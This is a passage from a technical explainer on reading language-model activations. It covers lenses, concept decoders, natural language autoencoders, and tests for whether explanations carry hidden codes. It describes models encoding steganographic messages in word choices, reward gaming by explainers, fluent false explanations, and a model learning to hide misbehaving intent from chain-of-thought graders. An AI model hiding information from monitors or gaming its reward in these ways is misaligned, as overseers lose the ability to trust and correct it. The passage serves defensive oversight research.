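A lens also misses information that the model uses but isn't about to put into words. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the next word of a passage in the past tense, it continued in that tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. "Past" did appear when the model was asked about the time of the events in the same passage. So an overseer who finds no "deception" in a readout can't conclude that deception plays no part in the computation.

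*Patchscopes* (2024) puts these methods into one framework. An experimenter takes the activation from a source (a prompt, a token position, a model and a layer) and writes it into a target specified in the same four ways. The logit lens amounts to moving an activation straight to the last layer, where only the unembedding remains. Inserting an activation into an explainer's prompt moves it to the beginning of another network. An experimenter can also move it into a middle layer while the model reads a prompt that asks for a description. The layers above normally process similar vectors, and the answer can be several words long.

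An untrained model may base its description on what the prompt suggests rather than on the inserted activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the activation. A single-word readout at least comes from a fixed calculation on the activation.

### Concepts longer than one token

Many concepts don't fit into one token, so single-word readouts can't fully express them. Gong and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first represent the concept of a black hole. The Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, but that word would fit black coffee equally well. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" has the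 same average.

Concept Lens is a method with two stages. In the first, the model gets the original prompt and a token from the lens's list, and completes the token into candidate concepts. In the second, the model reads each candidate in a fixed text that asks it to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Subtracting the usual activation values from those on the Paris sentence gives a vector for the candidate. Concept Lens ranks the candidates and ordinary tokens together by how well their vectors match the original activation.

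To check these vectors, Gong and colleagues split single-token words in two (such as "air" and "port") and tried to find the original word's direction among 500 candidates. The correct direction ranked first at least 98% of the time, compared with at most 67% when they used the first fragment or the average of both.

On 2,400 sentences like the black-hole one, the intended concept reached the top ten 36.6% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a newer lens called R-lens, averaged over five models. With Template Lens, which scores a list of concepts fixed in advance, the rate was 21.7%. Most failures came from the first stage. When the experimenters added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten 80–99% of the time, depending on the model and lens.

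The first stage relies on the prompt, and a capable model can guess "black hole" from the sentence without any activation. The models completed the concept 89.9% of the time when given the sentence and the right first token. The evidence about the activation therefore comes from the second stage, and from experiments in which swapping one concept's vector for another's shifted the answers in the expected direction.

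### A bottleneck of learned concepts

Another way to control the message is to restrict what it can contain. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a dictionary of 32,768 concepts between the activation and the network that answers questions about it. Each concept is a direction in activation space. For an activation a, the encoder computes

a′ = V · TopK(Ua + b),

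where U scores the activation against every concept, b is a vector of constants, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and V turns the result into a vector that the decoder can take as input. The decoder is a copy of the target model with some extra trainable weights. It sees the question, but the encoder doesn't, so the encoder can't tailor its 16 concepts to the answer.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text cut into segments of 16 tokens. The target processes two segments, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. Many concepts tend to stop being used during this training, including nearly a third of all concepts in one training run. To counter this, Huang and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls unused concepts towards activations they almost match. They then freeze the encoder and train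 the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user.

The concepts have no names during training. An automated system names each one afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Some of the names are odd. When the target had been told that its user had male-pattern genetic predispositions, the relevant concepts included one labelled as the token "Jeff" and one as the name "Luis". Neither label contains the word "male", though an auditor could guess what the two have in common.

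These labels also describe only what activates a concept in the encoder, and the decoder may use that concept differently. The decoder keeps training after the encoder is frozen, so its use of a concept can change while the label stays the same.

The bottleneck's effect on accuracy depends on the task. With enough training text, the decoder matched an explainer with full access to the activations at inferring a user's gender and age. Huang and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what it normally refuses to do. When the harmful request was part of a dream, the decoder recognised it in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, sixteen concepts were apparently too few to carry the request. Removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success, even though the decoder had never trained on raw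 activations.

In return for this loss, an auditor can trace an answer to a short list of concepts. Llama-3.1-8B usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, a strongly active concept had a label that mentioned legal contexts. This is limited support, because the same label mentions full stops and future events, so the concept may be active on plenty of harmless text. An active concept also needn't be the reason for a refusal.

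A second case is more convincing. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder attributed some of these errors to date concepts, which were active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is evidence that those neurons help cause it.

### Discrete words and continuous vectors

The decoder receives the 16 concepts and a real-valued strength for each. The next table gives upper limits on how much information different messages can carry, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 16 bits per real number.

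| Message | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One token | 17 bits |
| 16 of 32,768 concepts, without strengths | 196 bits |
| 16 of 32,768 concepts, with strengths | 452 bits |
| An explanation of 500 tokens | 8,600 bits |
| A vector with 4,096 entries | 65,536 bits |

Networks can't use all of this capacity, because many slightly different vectors have the same effect. But a single vector can still hold far more information than a page of text, and labeling it with the nearest word loses almost all of that information.

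The word nearest to a learned vector can be misleading, as research on continuous prompts has shown. A continuous prompt is a sequence of learned vectors placed before a frozen model's input to make it do a task. The natural way to read one is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained such prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while also pulling the vectors towards the words of an unrelated text. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest words formed an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion.

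Averaged over 62 unrelated texts, the words overlapped at least 94% with the chosen text on four of the five tasks, while accuracy fell by no more than 2%. Pulling the prompts towards a correct description of the task reduced accuracy about as much as pulling them towards irrelevant text. The mismatch was easier to achieve with larger models. On one sentiment task, the accuracy loss fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest.

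Khashabi and colleagues explain this with geometry. Each word is the best match for every vector in a region that contains infinitely many. A deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region, so the region around any word can contain a vector that makes the network do almost any task. They searched for such vectors deliberately, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces them. But the logit lens also labels a vector with its best-matching words, which is why experiments that change the vector and observe the output are valuable.

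An older line of work tried to translate continuous messages by their effect on a listener. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied pairs of networks that learned to cooperate in simple games by sending each other vectors of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross paths without colliding. Andreas and colleagues treated a message's meaning as the belief it gives a listener about the speaker's situation. For a message z and a listener who sees x_b, this belief is the probability distribution

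β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

over what the speaker might be seeing, x_a. The best translation of a vector is the human phrase that leads to the most similar belief, averaged over the situations in which the messages occur. They measured dissimilarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

They considered translating by the listener's actions instead, but rejected this because it can produce false translations. In their example, one language has a word for each shape, while the other can say only that a shape has "few" or "many" sides. A listener has to pull a lever marked with the shape's size. For some arrangements of shapes, the listener pulls the right lever for a hexagon only when told "few", which is false. Translating by belief gives "many", which leads the listener to pull the wrong lever but gives them a more accurate idea of the shape.

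Accurate beliefs still limit how bad outcomes can be. If the average divergence is at most D and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. When D is 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing.

In the driving game, translation preserved only some of the content. A listener had to pick the speaker's situation from two options, so guessing would succeed half the time. Networks that shared a language succeeded 85% of the time. When Andreas and colleagues translated the networks' messages for a model of a human listener, the model succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 45% for a translation based on which phrases people used in similar situations. Some of the loss may come from the listener model, which reached only 77% on messages that people had written.

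Their approach would expose a swapped code, because it would translate "a recipe" as "a story about a dog" if the trained reader understood it that way. But it needs many examples where someone knows what the speaker saw, and the dictionary may be out of date as soon as the networks train further. Translating paragraphs is also much harder than choosing from a set of short phrases.

### Where training can still move the meanings

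Writing the explanation in tokens removes one of these problems. Whenever the explainer writes "dog", the reconstructor receives exactly the embedding of "dog", so no extra information can be encoded in the difference between a vector and its nearest word. However, the explainer and reconstructor can still learn to use "dog" to mean something else.

In the dog and recipe example, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), training can make every explanation false while the reconstruction error stays at 0, without changing any word embedding or layer. It only has to change the affine maps at the two ends. Suppose that the explainer initially describes both activations accurately and the reconstructor recovers them perfectly. If the insertion map then swaps the two entries, the explainer receives (0, 1) for the dog story and writes "a recipe". The reconstructor reads this as (0, 1), and if its output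 map also swaps the entries, the result is (1, 0), which is correct. In a real model, two such maps could swap "trademark" and "copyright" in the same way if each has its own direction.

The shared embedding therefore gives the networks a common starting point and makes it much easier to teach them ordinary usage, but they can still drift from it. A cautious developer could fit both maps while the explainer is still learning from readable examples and then freeze them. That would prevent drift through changes to the maps, but the layers could still change.

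## Keeping the text close to natural language during training

An explainer's wording can move away from ordinary usage over hundreds of reinforcement learning updates. Researchers call this language drift, and observed it years before anyone trained networks to explain activations.

In 2019, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela studied drift with a translation game. One network translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. Both networks had first learned from human translations, but when they trained on the reward alone, the English drifted away from natural English. The researchers got the best results by combining two remedies. They scored the English with a language model, which helped keep it grammatical, and required it to match a picture of the scene (visual grounding), which helped keep its meaning.

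Developers of explainers can copy the first remedy, but they have no equivalent of the picture. The closest substitute is the passage given to the target model, which they can use to confirm only claims about that passage.

A year later, Yuchen Lu and colleagues proposed seeded iterated learning, which uses neither a language-model score nor pictures. They repeatedly copy the current network, train the copy on the task for a while, and then train the original to imitate text that the copy writes. The idea comes from theories that human languages stay regular because learners who hear only a limited sample pick up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. The method reduced drift and improved task performance in a Lewis signalling game and in the translation game.

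Explainers for activations mostly rely on simpler devices, starting with the examples they see before reinforcement learning.

### Warm start

The warm start gives the explainer and the reconstructor their first examples. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' recipe, Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that stops at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last item must describe the very end of the passage. The explainer learns to write this list from the activation at the passage's final token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the list. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses a similar method for Qwen3-8B, with two or three features per list and five positions in each of 100,000 web documents.

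Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start because their early runs produced garbled text. FVE rose in those runs too, so developers have to read samples to detect this failure. The warm-start examples have a lasting influence on style. Claude wrote its lists as short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the explainers were still writing that way at the end of training.

Claude's lists may also have a lasting influence on content. Claude never sees the activation, so its lists are guesses about what a model might be computing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt steers Claude toward certain answers. They hoped to limit this bias by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, since ordinary text has no assistant whose motives Claude might speculate about, but they didn't study this carefully.

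The experiment with deliberately false descriptions, mentioned earlier, was one of three in which researchers changed the descriptions Claude wrote for a Qwen2.5-7B explainer and measured whether the changes persisted through reinforcement learning. In the first, they added a sentence to every description declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the explainer reliably ended with this sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions through metaphors, such as ones about merchant fleets. This was slightly harder to remove, with Carthage still appearing in 9% of explanations after 100 steps but only 0.6% after 200.

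In the third experiment, Claude tried to make every statement false. The next table compares the result with a normal warm start. A claim counts as plausible if a grader judged it true of the passage.

| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
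| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The sentence about Carthage disappeared and the false statements stayed, which makes sense given what the reward measures. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and takes up room in an explanation limited to 150 tokens. False descriptions can still help the reconstructor because they differ from passage to passage. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which subject.

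A less alarming interpretation is that the few correct details, such as the last word of each passage, accounted for most of the FVE. In a side experiment, an explainer trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Both explanations could be partly right, and the results don't distinguish between them.

On either interpretation, reinforcement learning removes wording that doesn't help reconstruction but can't be relied on to remove falsehoods. In the normal run, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds while FVE rose. But Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained explainers for Claude models. Still, it seems wise to check a sample of explanations against their passages as soon as the warm start ends. If most of the claims are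 false at that point, more training is unlikely to fix them.

### The KL penalty

The warm start determines only where the text begins, so developers add a penalty for moving away from it. In the usual version, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, the penalty compares the explainer's probabilities for the next token with those it had just after the warm start. The explainer's penalised reward for describing an activation h is

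reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β · KL,

where β is the weight of the penalty. KL is the average, over the explanations z that the explainer writes, of

log p(z | h) − log p_ref(z | h),

with p for the explainer's current probabilities and p_ref for the reference model's. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

Suppose one explainer writes plain text, with an average reconstruction error of 0.30 and a KL of 5 nats. Another has learned a garbled shorthand with a lower error of 0.22 but a KL of 60 nats. Their rewards depend on β as follows.

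| β | Plain text | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.30 − 0.005 = −0.305 | −0.22 − 0.060 = −0.280 |
| 0.005 | −0.30 − 0.025 = −0.325 | −0.22 − 0.300 = −0.520 |

The garbled text scores better at the lower weight, and the plain text scores better at the higher one. Their scores are equal when the extra penalty matches the gain in reconstruction, which happens when 55β = 0.08, or β is about 0.00145.

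The weight can also be too high. Suppose the explainer had an error of 0.35 at the end of the warm start, where KL is 0 by definition. Moving to the plain text lowers the error by 0.05 but adds a penalty of 5β, so above β = 0.01 the explainer does best by not changing. The useful weights in this example therefore lie between 0.00145 and 0.01. In practice, the weight is probably too high if FVE barely rises, and probably too low if KL climbs quickly along with FVE.

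KL weights don't transfer well between projects. Bazzani and Mossing use 0.01, but whether that is strict depends on the rest of the calculation. If a program averages KL over the tokens of a 150-token explanation instead of summing it, the garbled text's KL is only 0.4, and the weight that produces a tie rises from 0.00145 to about 0.22.

The form of the reward also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the logarithm of the error. The gain from garbling is then ln(0.30/0.22), or about 0.31, and the two texts tie at a penalty weight of 0.31/55, or about 0.0056. A weight of 0.005, which was ample without the logarithm, now lets the garbled text score higher. More generally, when the error is 0.2, the logarithm makes a small improvement count five times as much, so the same penalty constrains the text less. This may be why their informal runs without the logarithm produced better writing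 at the same FVE.

### Fluent text that is false

A third explainer could write fluent but false text with a KL of 5 nats and an error of 0.30. At β = 0.005 its reward is −0.325, the same as that of the plain text, which is assumed here to be true. If the false text reconstructs slightly better, with an error of 0.29, it gets the higher reward. Raising β doesn't help, because both texts have the same KL penalty.

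A reference model that also receives the activation can penalise false labels, but only where the warm start trained it well. Suppose that, given the activation from a story about a dog, the reference writes "a story about a dog" 99% of the time and "a recipe" 1% of the time. An explainer that always writes "a recipe" for that activation has a KL divergence from the reference of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. With β = 0.005, the penalty is 0.023, so training still favours the false label if it lowers the error by more than that.

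A penalty for departing from the reference deters false claims less when the reference is unreliable. If the reference makes a false claim half of the time, making that claim every time adds only ln 2, or 0.7 nats, to the penalty. In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, about four-fifths of the claims were already false after a normal warm start. Penalizing departures from such a reference may well make it harder to learn the truth.

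*Cycle consistent activation oracles* instead describes a penalty for diverging from the base model, intended to keep the descriptions coherent. Because a base model has learned ordinary English but not how to read activations, this penalty can discourage garbled text but does little to prevent fluent text about the wrong thing.

Even for style, the penalty only slows the decline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grader score the writing at successive points in training and found that its quality fell steadily. They weren't surprised, because nothing in the reward favours good writing.

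An explanation from Bazzani and Mossing's standard explainer illustrates the decline. The passage it explains announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as the prize, and breaks off after "raise awareness of". The explanation's last paragraph is mostly near-quotations, such as "promote the awareness of" and "highlight the awareness of", with little to connect them. A person can still work out the subject, but the explanation also wrongly places the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, and nothing in the style distinguishes these errors from the correct parts.

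Grading writing quality throughout a run is more useful for monitoring than a single grade at the end. A developer can choose a fixed set of activations before training, explain them again every 50 steps or so, and plot writing quality beside FVE and KL. If writing quality falls while FVE barely changes, it's probably time to stop. FVE grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so late steps improve reconstruction very little as the text drifts further from natural language.

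Stopping training early may reduce an explainer's usefulness less than the FVE curve suggests. Bazzani and Mossing tested explainers throughout 500 steps of reinforcement learning, on tasks such as describing the method behind a mathematical answer. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising, but others stayed flat or fell, even as the reconstruction reward continued to improve.

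### Limits on length

A cap on length stops the explainer from copying a long passage in full. Bazzani and Mossing limit explanations to 150 tokens and take activations from passages of up to 300 tokens.

However, an explainer may not need the whole passage. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and has to convey the last one. Its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard explainer. A reconstructor that saw only the passage's last 12 tokens reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system, so a quotation that takes up less than a tenth of the allowance could account for most of the score. The KL penalty does little to prevent such quotation, because quotations from ordinary text are also ordinary text. The longest run of words that an explanation shares with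 its passage is a direct and easily computed measure of this copying. Bazzani and Mossing doubt that the copying matters much so far, since their version did about as well as the standard one on most other tests.

A cap also leaves the explainer free to fill the whole allowance. A length penalty gives it a reason to stop, by subtracting λ for every token:

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β · KL − λ · (number of tokens).

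An experimenter trained several Qwen3-8B explainers that differed only in the length penalty λ, each for 250 steps from the same warm start. With λ = 0.001, explanations were 28% shorter than with no penalty, and FVE was 0.007 higher, which is probably noise. With λ = 0.002, they were about 40% shorter and FVE was 0.015 lower. They were still getting shorter when training ended.

Much of an ordinary explanation seems to do nothing for reconstruction. This isn't surprising, because the KL penalty favours the length and format of the warm-start examples, and without a length penalty there is no reason to leave anything out. Some of the reduction in length came from terser wording and some from omitted content, but the experimenter couldn't tell how much came from each. The difference matters because readers benefit from losing repeated phrases, but would miss important information if an explanation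 left out that the model suspects it is being tested.

A strong length penalty shows which content the reward depends on most. With λ = 0.03, ten tokens reduce the reward by 0.3. A few explanations were empty, and most shrank to a few words repeating the end of the input or to just its last token, which an auditor already knows.

Pressure for brevity can also damage the language. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models appear to have learned to omit words such as "the" and "is" from their chains of thought, perhaps to save space. The result is mostly coherent but tiring to read, and further compression could produce a shorthand that outsiders can't follow. A developer who uses a length penalty should therefore check for missing function words and track KL per token, since total KL can fall just because the text is shorter.

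One proposed refinement is to score the reconstruction at several points in the text, so that the explainer learns to put the most important information first. A person in a hurry could then read only the beginning. But fixed scoring points might lead to contorted phrasing, because some activations need more words than others and all would have to fit into the same 16 tokens. The explainer could instead mark the end of each part itself, with a length penalty on the tokens between marks.

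### Freezing or varying the readers

The simplest way to keep the reconstructor from adapting is to train it during the warm start and then freeze it. A frozen reconstructor still maps "a recipe" to its original meaning, so using the phrase to mean something else no longer improves reconstruction.

Freezing the reconstructor creates a different problem. It learns to read only the sort of text it trained on, and its output on other text is largely accidental. An explainer that tries many wordings can therefore find odd ones that happen to produce good reconstructions. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, an account of an attempt to reproduce the method, reports that the explainer learned to exploit a frozen reconstructor, while training the reconstructor continuously made the reward too noisy to be useful. The compromise was to retrain the reconstructor every 10 steps.

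That experience may not be general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues update their reconstructor at every step and get steady progress. In the length-penalty experiments, the reconstructor was accidentally frozen throughout reinforcement learning, but the experimenter repeated two of the runs with the mistake corrected and got similar results. Freezing may therefore make little difference over a few hundred steps, but it should matter more in long runs, where the explainer has more time to find the reconstructor's weaknesses.

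Using several readers makes both problems less likely to persist. Suppose that, in the dog and recipe example, half of the reward comes from the reconstructor that trains with the explainer and half from a frozen reader that understands English. The honest code then has an average error of 0. Gibberish has an error of 0 with the first reader and 0.5 with the second, for an average of 0.25. The swapped code has errors of 0 and 2, for an average of 1. The codes no longer have equal error, even though one of the readers still adapts.

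If every reconstructor trains on the explainer's output, they can all learn the same private code, so at least some of them need to learn English from other text. The reconstructors should also come from different base models if possible, since copies of one model are likely to share its errors. A wording that exploits one frozen reconstructor's errors may then fail with the others.

Denamganaï cites an experiment that suggests this wouldn't be a great burden. One model's reconstructor read explanations that another model's explainer had written for its own partner, and the resulting loss was equivalent to roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For a pair whose FVE had risen from 0.38 to 0.71, as in the Gemma-3-27B run, a loss of that size would bring FVE down to between 0.51 and 0.64. An outside reader can therefore recover most of what these explainers learn to convey,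 and an explainer trained with outside readers from the start could presumably close some of the gap.

But the same explanations relied heavily on invented quotations attributed to the input. An invented quotation can still help a different language model, because it suggests the right topic and style. Training with varied readers therefore pushes the explainer to use words in ways that other models understand, but does much less to make it accurate. The best warning sign is a gap between the scores from readers used in training and the score from a reader held out of it. If only the training score rises, the explainer is learning more about its readers than about activations.

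### A paraphraser between explainer and reader

A private code can leave the meanings of words unchanged and rely on choices that no human reader would notice, such as whether the explainer writes "large" or "big", or which of two facts it mentions first. Every statement in a text could be accurate and the text could still carry a hidden message. The KL penalty would hardly increase, because both options are ordinary English.

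One proposal is to put a paraphraser between the explainer and the reader during training. The explainer writes z, another language model rewrites it as P(z), and the reconstructor sees only the rewritten version. The error in the reward becomes

‖h − R(P(z))‖².

Anything the paraphraser removes can't help reconstruction, so training doesn't reward the explainer for including it. The proposal recommends several unrelated paraphrasers from model families other than the target's, because a paraphraser from the target's family might preserve the wording choices that encode hidden information.

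How much hidden information survives paraphrasing depends heavily on how thoroughly the paraphraser rewrites the text. Suppose the explainer can choose between two equally good synonyms in 20 places, which lets it hide 20 bits. If the paraphraser chooses again at random each time, none of those bits survive. If it keeps the explainer's word 60% of the time and switches it otherwise, each choice can carry at most 0.03 bits, or about 0.6 bits in total. But if it keeps the word 90% of the time, each choice can carry up to 0.53 bits, and the explanation can still hide more than 10 bits, enough to pick out one item from a list of a thousand.

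A good paraphraser also preserves false statements. If the explainer and reconstructor use "a recipe" to refer to dog stories, and the paraphraser changes it to "cooking instructions", they can use the new phrase in the same way. The proposal acknowledges another drawback. Developers can now test for hidden codes by paraphrasing finished explanations, but an explainer trained against paraphrasing will pass that test even if its explanations still hide something.

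Paraphrasing explanations before they reach the reconstructor does not keep the original text readable. A capable language model can often guess what a garbled sentence means and rewrite it in clean English. The reward then stays high, and the explainer's own text can keep getting worse as long as the paraphraser can follow it. Developers should therefore either keep the KL penalty or give auditors the paraphrased text, since that is the version the reward tests.

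Paraphrasing the explanations takes considerable compute, but probably not a prohibitive amount. In Bazzani and Mossing's set-up, each step involves 256 activations with eight candidate explanations each, so 500 steps would need about a million paraphrases. The paraphraser also adds noise. If it happens to preserve the meaning of one candidate better than another, the explainer is rewarded for luck. Averaging over several paraphrases would reduce this noise but multiply the number of paraphrases needed.

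It isn't clear that current explainers need paraphrasing during training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased finished explanations, FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that little information was hidden in the wording. Paraphrasing during training is easier to justify in long training runs, or when a developer has reason to think the target model, and thus its copies, might conceal something. A developer can check whether it is working by comparing scores under the training paraphrasers with scores under one that wasn't used in training.

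### Keeping graders away from the wording

All these methods apply some training pressure to the text. For chains of thought, developers can instead give the text no reward of its own, using a grader that scores the model's final answer without access to the reasoning that led to it.

A chain of thought is useful to overseers only while the model has no incentive to make it look better. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that chains of thought, like activations, may contain information that the model is trained not to show in its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. If a grader saw that intent in the chain of thought and lowered the reward, the model could learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader removes this incentive, though training on the answers still affects the chain of thought by favouring whatever reasoning tends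 to produce rewarded answers.

The rule is easy to break by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines a case in which graders saw chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's analysis presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

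OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it measures monitorability both during training and before deployment. Measuring it during training is sensible because a developer who waits until the end may have no readable version left to go back to.

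A learned explanation can't have the same protection, because the explainer produces only the explanation and any reward has to depend on that text. Developers can still avoid adding a judge that grades the wording or the claims directly, and two attempts to use such a judge suggest that they should at least be careful.

Bazzani and Mossing tried penalising false claims throughout training. The explanations then made fewer false claims, but apparently because they had become vaguer and more hedged. Penalising errors encourages vagueness because vague claims are less likely to be false. For the Korean-language event, the explanation no longer named the wrong universities, but described an academic event or presentation in a "likely university setting", and the rest was similarly vague.

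They then used the judge only for 50 extra steps after ordinary training. The judge gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and they added 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4 to the reward, which changed it by at most about 0.02 in either direction. This term still accounted for roughly half of the variation in reward. They instructed the judge to give almost no credit for vague statements, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on another grader's scale.

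Dingeto tried rewarding explainers for making claims that the reconstruction depends on, hoping to remove decorative details. The reward went up, but individual claims showed no improvement when checked independently. The explainers had mainly learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

A KL penalty is less prone to this kind of evasion because the explainer can do no better than match a fixed set of probabilities, whereas a judge's score can keep rising as the explainer learns what raises it. A developer who wants to use a judge can limit this learning by using it only for a short phase at the end of training, and can then compare the explainer's writing with that of the checkpoint from just before that phase.

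## Testing whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

A training run can finish with a high FVE, a low KL and explanations that read well, even though the reconstructor relies on a private code rather than the words' ordinary meaning. Reading the explanations won't reveal this, because the code can consist entirely of good English. But the code works only if the reconstructor has learned it and receives the explainer's exact wording. A developer can therefore test for a code by altering the text or replacing the reconstructor, then measuring how the reconstruction score changes.

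### Rewriting the explanation

The cheapest test keeps the reader and changes the wording.

1. Collect a few hundred explanations of activations that the explainer never trained on, and measure their FVE.
2. Have another language model rewrite each explanation without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it into French or shuffling its paragraphs.
3. Give the rewritten explanations to the same reconstructor and measure FVE again.
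4. Repeat this with checkpoints from earlier in training, back to the end of the warm start.

The 20 synonym choices in the earlier example can hide 20 bits, enough to specify the activation's position along one direction to about one part in a million. Suppose this direction accounts for 5% of the variance and the rest of the text gives no information about it. Hiding the position in the synonyms then raises FVE by 0.05. If a paraphraser picks its own synonyms, the reconstructor decodes a random position instead. The average squared error of a random guess is twice the variance, so FVE falls by 0.10, twice what the code added.

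Paraphrasing also removes a little real meaning, so FVE will drop somewhat even if the explainer uses words in their ordinary sense. This is why step 4 is needed. The drop at the end of the warm start is a reasonable baseline because reinforcement learning hasn't yet rewarded the explainer for encoding hidden information. If a code develops later, the drop should grow.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this test on their own explainers. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop didn't widen over training. Removing contradictory claims to make the text coherent and compressing it to two or three sentences each caused a much larger drop, which may have grown late in training.

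They attribute these larger losses to the information that the rewrites remove, which is plausible. An explanation that calls a passage both a news report and a press release contradicts itself, but the reconstructor can use both guesses to produce something in between. However, a code hidden in the contradictions would cause the same losses, so these two rewrites can't show whether there is one.

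Dingeto tried a wider range of changes on the released Qwen2.5-7B pair, using 598 web passages. In the next table, a score of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The score stays mostly intact when the wording changes but falls almost to zero without the content words, so the reconstructor is mainly using what the words mean. Shuffling individual words lowers the score far more than shuffling paragraphs because it destroys most of the meaning. The synonym result doesn't rule out a small code. If the substitution scrambled such a code completely, the code could have contributed up to 0.14 to the score, though some of that drop probably comes from synonyms that don't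 quite fit. Denamganaï, testing what appears to be the same pair, found a median drop of only 2.1% on a different scale.

### Swapping in an independent reader

The second test leaves the text alone and replaces the reconstructor.

1. Train a second reconstructor for the same target model, on descriptions from another source. It must never see the explainer's output.
2. Give the explainer's texts to both reconstructors and compare their scores.
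3. Compare the two again on plain descriptions that neither has seen.

Step 3 is needed because the independent reconstructor may be worse overall. Suppose the original scores 0.80 on the explainer's texts and the independent one scores 0.60. If they score 0.55 and 0.50 on plain descriptions, then 0.05 of the 0.20 gap reflects the independent reconstructor's lower general ability, and the other 0.15 is specific to the explainer's texts. Some of that 0.15 could be harmless familiarity with the explainer's style, since reconstructors do specialise. Specialisation partly explains why the Qwen reconstructor's score fell from 0.84 to 0.27 when Dingeto gave it the passage itself instead of an explanation.

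The descriptions in step 1 shouldn't come from the explainer's warm start either. In the experiment where Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions, a second reader trained on those descriptions would have learned to link the same falsehoods to the same subjects, and the explainer would have passed as honest.

Developers who download an explainer will usually have to train the independent reader themselves. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* presents its explainer and reconstructor for use together.

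### Flipping one claim at a time

A high score for a whole explanation doesn't show which of its claims contributed. The third test examines them individually.

1. Have a language model list the specific claims in an explanation.
2. Write a copy of the explanation in which one claim has changed to a different one, such as "trademark" to "copyright".
3. Check that nothing else has changed.
4. Reconstruct the activation from both versions and compare the scores.
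5. Count the claim as one the reconstruction depends on if the score drops by more than a chosen threshold.

Dingeto uses the normalised score

r = (c − f) / (1 − f),

where c is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the activation. The chance level f is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from unrelated texts. If c is 0.90 and f is 0.60, the score is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If flipping a claim lowers c to 0.89, the score becomes 0.29/0.40, or 0.725. The drop of 0.025 passes a threshold of 0.02 and fails one of 0.05.

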